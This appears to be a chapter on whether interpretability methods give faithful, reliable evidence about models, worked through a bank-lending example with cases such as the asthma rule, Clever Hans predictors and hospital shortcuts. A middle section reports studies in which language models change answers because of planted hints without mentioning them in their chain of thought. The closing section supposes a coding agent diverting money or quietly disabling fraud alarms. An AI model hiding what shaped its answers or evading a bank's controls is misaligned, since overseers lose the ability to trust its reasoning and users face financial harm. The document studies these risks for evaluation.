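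The claim that a dependable system must be interpretable is more plausible when nothing else can justify relying on the system. This happens when a failure would be catastrophic and too rare to measure, and the model might behave differently under test. Existing interpretability methods may still not provide enough understanding, and researchers dispute whether they could expose a deceptive model. If they can't, nobody is yet justified in relying on the system for that use, even if some explanation of its behavior is available.

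The premises do support the claim that interpretability is *useful*, and more useful in some situations than in others. Grote takes this approach to medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treating opacity as a problem insofar as it interferes with making sure that a model generalises or with helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Developers have less reason to make a model interpretable if they can achieve both goals in other ways.

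### From aspiration to requirement

A useful property can be worth requiring, but only if someone can check whether a system has it. Ramachandram and colleagues observe that many regulations call for transparency, but few define a "sufficient" explanation, and most do not specify how to evaluate explainability or which metrics to use. Under a clause such as "the scoring system shall be explainable", the bank can decide for itself that it has complied.

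A better interpretability requirement would follow the example of dependability engineering, where Avizienis and colleagues require a specification to state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for specified classes of faults in a given environment. It would name the people who must understand the model, the question they must be able to answer, the model version and conditions the requirement covers, and the success rate they must reach. Sheh and Monteath's categories can help in choosing the question. They classify explanations by source, by whether they cover training, and by whether they concern one decision or teach people about the model's behaviour in general. For a single decision, the question might be "How far would the debt ratio have to fall to change this refusal?", and an examiner can mark the answer right or wrong.

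The bank could also use *fault injection*, in which engineers insert faults on purpose to see whether a safeguard works. Suppose it trains 20 copies of the network and plants a hidden dependence on the applicant's town in ten of them. Validators who did not build the copies examine the weights and activations and say which ones are faulty. A second team tries to do the same but can only submit applications and read the scores. If the first team finds nine of the ten with few false alarms and the second finds five, looking inside the network has revealed faults that testing missed. If both teams find nine, the interpretability requirement adds cost but little benefit, at least for this fault.

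The bank would need many more copies for a precise estimate, because nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, which is another instance of the coverage problem. The bank would also have to repeat the trial after any substantial retraining, because the validators may not understand the retrained network.

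## When an explanation is faithful to the model

Validators who search a network for planted faults can check their findings against a list of those faults. An ordinary explanation has no such list, so people tend to judge it by whether it sounds right. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces its audience, and *faithfulness* is the degree to which it matches what actually produced the output. A language model's courteous refusal letter may give a plausible but wrong reason for the refusal, while a faithful account of what the hidden units in the bank's model did might convince few people.

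Only a faithful explanation is evidence about the model. Suppose investigators suspect that the network penalises one town (call this hypothesis $T$), and they receive an explanation $E$ that mentions only debt and late payments. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(\text{not }T\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid \text{not }T)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)}$$

If the method behind the explanation would have produced the same text whether or not the network used the town, the first fraction on the right is 1. The text then carries no information about the network, so the investigators should be exactly as suspicious as before, however convincing the text is. The applicant may still benefit from it, since paying off debt is often good advice.

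### What a Shapley value tells an applicant

*Feature attribution* assigns each input variable a share of one output. ("Feature" here means an input variable, not a pattern of activations.) A popular version borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. The share of input $i$ is

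$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when input $i$ switches from its baseline value to the applicant's value. The weights average this change over every order in which the inputs could switch. The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline output.

Suppose a strict model approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has both low debt and no late payments, while a lenient model approves if either condition holds. An applicant meets both conditions, and the baseline is someone who meets neither. In the strict model, whichever condition switches on first adds nothing and the other adds 1. In the lenient model, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. The share of low debt is therefore

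$$\text{strict: } \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.5\qquad \text{lenient: } \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.5$$

The other condition also gets 0.5 in both models. If the applicant then misses a payment, the strict model refuses the loan and the lenient model still approves it, although their attributions were identical.

The attributions are calculated correctly and are faithful as averages over orderings, but the applicant probably wanted to know what would happen if one condition failed, and an average doesn't show that. A baseline of someone who already has low debt would have helped, because it gives "no late payments" a share of 1 in the strict model and 0 in the lenient one. The *interaction* between the two conditions, $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$, would also have helped, because it is 1 for the strict model and −1 for the lenient one.

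The bank's 30 inputs have about a billion subsets, so in practice software such as SHAP estimates the values. Estimating adds some error, but the problem with the two loan models would remain even with exact values.

### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compares six attribution methods on the same predictions. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input. The other four use the *gradient*, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes.

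For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a news classifier, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. In most comparisons between two methods, under 10% of the words were in the same position on both lists. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs than on the defendants. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP's rankings of patches had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods' rankings of pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

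Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. For example, the hidden unit from the bank's network has a weight of 2.0 on debt ratio and 0.6 on late payments. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 and two late payments, the gradient ranks debt ratio first (2.0 against 0.6), while multiplying the gradient by the input, another of the six methods, ranks late payments first (1.2 against 1.0). Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in each input and the product measures how much each input contributed to the sum.

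Users often don't know which question an explanation method answers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered explanations that disagreed. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of responses in a separate study, practitioners either resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as using a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them. If a bank can see six explanations before choosing one, it can choose the one that looks best.

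### Three ways to test an explanation

**Removing inputs.** The tester replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest with baseline values and measures how far the score moves. If the explanation is faithful, the score should move further than when the same number of inputs are removed at random. But an application with its income set to zero and everything else unchanged may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may move for that reason alone. A version called Remove and Retrain avoids this by deleting the inputs from the training data and retraining the model. Krishna and colleagues point out that this requires access to the model. The retrained network may also have learned to infer the missing inputs from others, in which case the test describes the new network better than the old one. Another weakness is that removing either condition alone has no effect in the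 lenient loan model.

**Intervening on activations** tests a claim about what happens inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes two common forms. In one, the tester runs a circuit claimed to produce a behaviour without the rest of the network, as OpenAI did with its quotation-mark circuit, and counts how often the circuit's output differs from the full network's.

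The other form starts with a proposed algorithm. Suppose a validator believes that five hidden units record whether an applicant has heavy debt, and that the network refuses anyone with both heavy debt and late payments. The validator

1. runs the network on an applicant with heavy debt and records the activations of those five units;
2. runs it on an applicant with light debt and late payments, overwriting the five activations with the recorded ones;
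3. checks whether the network now refuses, as the algorithm predicts.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. But Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over whether such interventions can activate dormant pathways, which would misrepresent how the network normally works.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used random weights to test methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They computed a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the top, and recomputed the map after each step. A map that explains what the network learned should change as the learned weights are removed. Gradient maps did, but maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. Some of the maps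 looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training data.

Maps from two other methods were more misleading. They still showed a recognisable bird after the weights in several layers had been randomised, so someone judging by eye would probably have accepted them, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and the Guided Backpropagation maps again highlighted plausible parts of the image.

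*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these tests depend on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the task contains several objects and only one determines the label. Passing also doesn't prove that a method is faithful, because one that used the weights to seed a random pattern would pass.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model but randomised part of the autoencoder, for example by fixing its feature directions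 at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted editing of the model's behaviour.

The rest of each crippled autoencoder still learned from the data, so its features may still be meaningful. But the comparison undermines the use of those scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%.

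### Planted hints in a chain of thought

A chain of thought looks like a model's explanation of how it reached its answer. Researchers can't easily compare it with the model's internal computation, so they add something to the prompt that could change the answer and see whether the model mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

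Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The table gives the share of those runs in which each model acknowledged the hint, according to two classifiers. One was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other looked for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

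| Model | Developer | Claude judge (%) | Keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 90 | 98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 85 | 95 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | AI2 | 81 | 72 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 75 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 75 | 95 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 73 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 68 | 99 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 63 | 75 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Nvidia | 61 | 67 |
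| OLMo-3-7B-Think | AI2 | 57 | 80 |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 56 | 67 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 40 | 37 |

DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice what Anthropic found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge's standard was looser. In Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three classifiers gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% on identical runs, so the choice of judge matters. A contract that required "90% faithful reasoning" would mean little unless it also named the judge.

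Comparisons within one set-up are more informative. As judged by Claude, models acknowledged hints framed as unauthorised access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but hints framed as their own earlier answer in only 35.5%. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

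Results for commercial models on medical questions were worse. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini adopted a wrong hint in 74–85% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its cases, and the other two almost never did.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a bias in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that give contradictory answers to a pair of questions and defend both. A bank could run the same test by asking whether applicant A is riskier than applicant B, and then whether B is riskier than A. If the model gives a fluent argument for "yes" both times, the two arguments can't describe a consistent comparison.

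Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any verbal account of a highly parallel computation must leave things out, so a missing hint may show that the explanation is incomplete, not that it is unfaithful. The 2026 version of the paper found that larger token budgets raised the rate at which models acknowledged hints to as much as 90% in some settings. It also found that a hint can influence the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned there. These are good reasons not to read the percentages as rates of lying. Still, the test counts only runs in which the hint changed the answer, and an explanation that omits what changed the answer is not much use to someone investigating it.

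METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives a more useful reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It first reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then made the clues harder, for instance by hiding the answer in a sum that the model had to work out. Among 21,272 runs in which the model had to write out its reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which it may have omitted both its main steps and any mention of the clue. A detector that read the reasoning caught 99.3% of clue use and wrongly flagged about 4% of solutions that didn't use the clue.

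METR prompted the models to use the clues, and it counted a chain of thought as faithful if it showed the working, even if the model misdescribed where the clue came from. Given those limits, the results suggest that a chain of thought is good evidence about reasoning the model needs to write down, but weak evidence about influences that can affect its answer without being written down. A prejudice against one town would probably be one of those influences. Some forms of training can also make written reasoning less faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

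Most of these experiments evaluate a whole response. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (September 2026) points out that they do not show what each reasoning step contributes. It cites work from earlier that year in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. Those later steps can be readable but have no effect on the answer.

### Several accounts of one network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. From this they conclude that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. More than one explanation may still fit the same model.

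Méloux and colleagues tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be validly interpreted as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. Both could be located in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the search found 159 ways to do so. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they differ on which steps the network takes or where it takes them.

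Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so models that do many things may have fewer competing explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that read handwritten digits.

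Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between activations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, for the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Those models could not do the task, so the accuracy must have come from the mapping. Restricting the mapping to linear functions prevents this, but the test then assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways.

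How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that one could settle for explanations that predict and control behaviour, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make identical predictions. The bank sometimes needs more than that. Suppose two accounts of its network pass every test, but only one involves the applicant's town. The validators should look for an application on which the two accounts predict different scores, and run it. If they report only the first account that passed, they may reassure the bank about a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

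### Grading the methods

Since no single test is enough, Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, proposed to grade interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence, which they call TRUST:

1. The model predicts well, the explanation reflects its internal logic, and the information is useful to a stated audience.
2. Independent experts have reviewed the explanations, ideally without knowing which are genuine and which are deliberate fakes.
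3. Similar inputs produce similar explanations, and different readers understand them in the same way.
4. The method works on dozens of datasets, including some where the right explanation is known.
5. The explanation leads to a new prediction, and an experiment or trial confirms it.

Sanchez and Yu graded four methods. Iterative random forests (iRF) look for combinations of inputs that recur across many decision trees. CD-T finds circuits in language models. SPEX finds interactions between inputs, which would distinguish the strict loan model from the lenient one. Generative causal testing (GCT) turns a model of brain activity into a hypothesis about what a brain region responds to, then tests it by playing specially written stories to people in a scanner.

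| Tier | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accurate, faithful and useful | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Reviewed by experts | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Stable and understood alike | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4. Tried on many datasets | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Confirmed by a new experiment | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

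The strongest evidence for iRF comes from a heart disease study, in which laboratory experiments confirmed four of five genes and gene interactions that iRF had suggested. But Yu helped develop all four methods, and iRF inspired the framework, so iRF's high grades are not an independent result. The grades are also verbal judgements without numerical thresholds, and another assessor might well give different ones.

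The framework's main advantage is that it separates kinds of evidence that people often confuse. GCT, for example, is graded "robust" on the fifth tier because its hypotheses can pass tests on real brains, but only "partial" on the first because a language model writes the summary and may oversimplify or invent what the underlying model had learned. A hypothesis can therefore be right about the brain but unfaithful to the model it came from. Similarly, if an applicant follows the bank's advice and gets the loan next time, that does not show that the advice described the network.

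## Reliability: being right for the right reasons

A model can get every test case right for a reason that stops holding once people start using it. Reliability, the continuity of correct service, always depends on stated conditions, such as a particular group of customers, application form and state of the economy. *Robustness* means staying reliable when those conditions change. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises people's activities from two motion sensors and may become far less accurate when one is unavailable.

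Conditions can also change over time at the site where a model is used. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its *AUC* was 0.76 on patients from roughly the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution about eleven months later. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing).

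### Why a test set can miss a shortcut

One common reason for such losses is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose one branch of the bank specialises in customers with debt problems, and the form records the branch. Network A judges applicants by their finances, while network B relies on the branch. Developers usually test a model on records they held back from the same collection, and on those records the two networks give different verdicts for only 2% of applicants. Their accuracies can't differ by more than two percentage points, because a case on which they agree counts equally for both:

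$$|\text{acc}_P(A)-\text{acc}_P(B)|\ \le\ P(A\neq B)=0.02$$

Here $P$ is the distribution the records come from. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't widen the gap. If the bank later spreads customers with debt problems across all its branches, the networks might disagree on a third of applicants, and only applications from after the change would show which network is better. B may even perform better on the old records.

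### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

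This was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The records therefore support an estimate of

$$P(\text{death}\mid \text{asthma, intensive care})$$

but a decision about whether to admit someone depends on

$$P(\text{death}\mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

which is much higher. Patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so the rule made the test score better. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says that the model is a good one for health insurers, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under ordinary care, and for that purpose the asthma rule is correct.

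The project's researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma rule too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

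### How a doctor edits an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a *generalized additive model*, which adds up separate contributions from each variable and from a few pairs of variables:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, each $f_j$ is a curve for one variable, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of variables. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The model used 46 variables and ten pairs, so a doctor could review the whole model as 56 graphs. On data from 14,199 patients, it reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

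The asthma graph showed the old rule because its value for asthmatic patients was below zero. Suppose asthma contributes −0.5 for some patient (an invented figure) and everything else adds up to −2.2. The total is −2.7, which corresponds to a 6% risk of death. A doctor could raise the predicted risk to 10% by deleting the asthma term, or to 15% by redrawing the graph at +0.5. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions as a whole. However, the repair would probably look like a mistake on the old test set, because the asthmatic patients in it did die less often.

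The graphs also showed that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease each lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the 1990s neural network had learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew, because the rule-based system had no rules about them. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Hospitals had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

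This is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal faults that testing misses, but the method has limits. The graphs show correlations, so a doctor has to work out that intensive care explains the asthma graph. If someone removes the asthma column and retrains the model, correlated variables such as wheezing may take over part of its effect. Large models are also harder to read in full. In a second study, on hospital readmissions, the model had 3,956 variables, and Caruana and colleagues examined its predictions for three patients instead of reading every graph.

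### Horses and hospitals

The best-known cases involving images date from 2018 to 2020. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.60% for the neural network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. Over all 20 categories, the Fisher vector classifier was much worse, at 60% against 72%.

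A form of feature attribution showed that a neural network relied on the horse and rider to recognise horses in photographs, while an older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner of each picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag there. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs came from Flickr, and the organisers and participants of the competition that used them had overlooked the tags for many years.

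The neural network also used a shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues did not notice when they looked through its attribution maps for all 20 categories. They then used a computer to group the maps and found a cluster of aeroplane pictures that the network recognised partly by the padding that made each picture square. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking images only by their source, with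 every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

A second network could tell which of the two training hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. This shows only that the information was available. To find out whether pneumonia detectors used it, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common the disease was at each hospital:

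| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The network with the misleading score of 0.931 did at least as well in Indiana as the networks trained on one hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. In that case, the shortcut inflated the expected performance more than it reduced the actual performance.

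The COVID-19 pandemic made this kind of error likely because training images were scarce. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that recent detectors relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. In the worst case, Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), a system can "just learn to recognize datasets".

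### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

In the horse example, the tag was visible and experts were looking at the maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations work in less favourable conditions. They planted shortcuts in training images, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all children in one age group, or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding that shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of the model's predictions to the matching category.

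They then scored how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the planted cue. Four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag on hand X-rays, but between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur. Even on models that ignored the tag, the maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so someone looking at them could easily have concluded that the tag mattered.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

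| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, attribution maps and concept scores lowered the rating of shortcut models by a point, to 3, and left normal models at 4. They therefore gave participants some useful information, but participants rejected shortcut models only when they had both a warning and concept scores. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so someone has to think of the tag before the method can test for it. The influential training images seem to have made people more cautious about every model.

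*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its measure compares explanations of models that use a shortcut with explanations of models that don't. The bank's validators would have only one network, with no shortcut-free version for comparison. They do have an advantage over people who study images, because an attribution method for the network reports on named inputs, and an unexpectedly large share for "branch" is easier to notice than a blur.

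### Predicting false statements from activations

Language models can state falsehoods as fluently as facts, and a warning would make them more reliable even if nobody could explain the error. One simple warning sign is disagreement. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, puts the same question to a model several times and checks whether the answers contradict one another. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and computes

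$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. Ten answers that all mean the same thing give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this catches only a subset of false statements. Agreement is also expensive to measure and, as *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, can fail when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

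The alternative is to train a probe on activations from statements that people or other models have labelled true or false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies this to long answers. It trains detectors to classify each entity a model mentions, such as a person's name, as hallucinated or not, and tests them on medical questions and mathematics that were not in the training data.

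*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 hallucination detectors on six datasets. Across 12 open-weight models, all weaker than today's best, a simple probe from 2023 had a mean AUC of 0.879 on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions, compared with 0.557 for agreement between repeated answers. On TruthfulQA, a collection of popular misconceptions, the figures were 0.706 and 0.539. Misconceptions are hard to detect by agreement because a model may repeat the same myth every time. The probe took about a tenth of a second per answer, whereas measuring agreement required running the model ten more times.

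Some of the detectors had learned shortcuts themselves. Four of the six datasets place a correct and an invented answer together in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached an AUC of 0.98 just by comparing the wording of the answers, without using a language model's activations. Their probe DRIFT, which reads activations at several depths, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Wording may also have helped on HaluBench. The wording comparison has an AUC of 0.77 there in the paper's main results, although a diagram in the same paper puts it near chance.

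The probe's advantage also depended on its training data. The next table shows AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B, with DRIFT trained only on HaluBench.

| Test data | DRIFT, trained on HaluBench | Agreement between answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluBench | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| HaluEval | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Legal | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Agreement needs no training, so it has nothing to lose when the data change, but in this study it was hardly better than guessing anywhere. The probe was much better on familiar data and roughly as poor as agreement on the rest. Training on the right data doesn't always help either. On RAGTruth, where a model answers from documents it has been given, the two best probes scored 0.47 and 0.46 even after training on that dataset. (The paper says that no method exceeded 0.57 there, but its own results list one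 at 0.78.)

A bank that uses a language model to read payslips could benefit from a probe trained on the errors the model makes in reading them. The bank would have to recheck both the probe and the model whenever employers changed their payslip format.

### What inspection adds to broader testing

Broader testing is the better place to start because it can reveal a problem before anyone has a theory about it. Zech and colleagues discovered the hospital problem by testing in Indiana and established its cause by varying the training data. Attribution maps helped only a little, mainly by highlighting the metal token.

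But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut may work just as well in a new hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that can learn to detect the chest tubes doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Since other hospitals use tubes too, the network might pass tests at all of them and still miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The asthma rule would also pass at any hospital that sends asthmatic patients to intensive care. A test could expose either fault only if it included patients who are rare in the records, and validators can learn which patients to look for by inspecting the model.

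DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such systems in clinics. The results of Adebayo and colleagues make that hard to accept as it stands, because a hospital could meet the requirement with a method that doesn't detect a blurred background. It would be more useful to require validators to list the cues that inspection finds and test each one by changing it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag. The bank could change only the branch on a thousand old applications and count how many decisions change. This test doesn't require access to the network's internals, but someone has to suspect the branch first.

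## Safety: evidence that a dangerous behaviour is absent

Once validators suspect that a network relies on the branch, they can test for it. Showing that a model has no dangerous tendencies, including ones nobody has thought of, is much harder, and safety arguments often depend on it.

*Safety* is the absence of severe harm to users, other people and the environment, which is different from reliability. An automatic gate that closes at ten every night, even when someone is standing in it, is reliable but will eventually crush someone. A lift that stops at the nearest floor and opens its doors whenever a sensor gives an odd reading is often out of service but hurts nobody. An ordinary accuracy score counts dangerous and harmless failures equally.

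Suppose the bank now uses a language model as an agent that writes and runs code in its payment systems. The agent could divert money or quietly switch off the fraud alarms, and the bank wants good evidence that it won't.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its *claim* specifies the system, the use and the harm. For example, a claim might be that this version of the agent, with these permissions, will not cause a loss of more than $1 million in a year. The *argument* divides the claim into smaller ones and gives reasons why the main claim holds if they all do. The *evidence* supports the smaller claims and might include test results, training records and monitoring logs.

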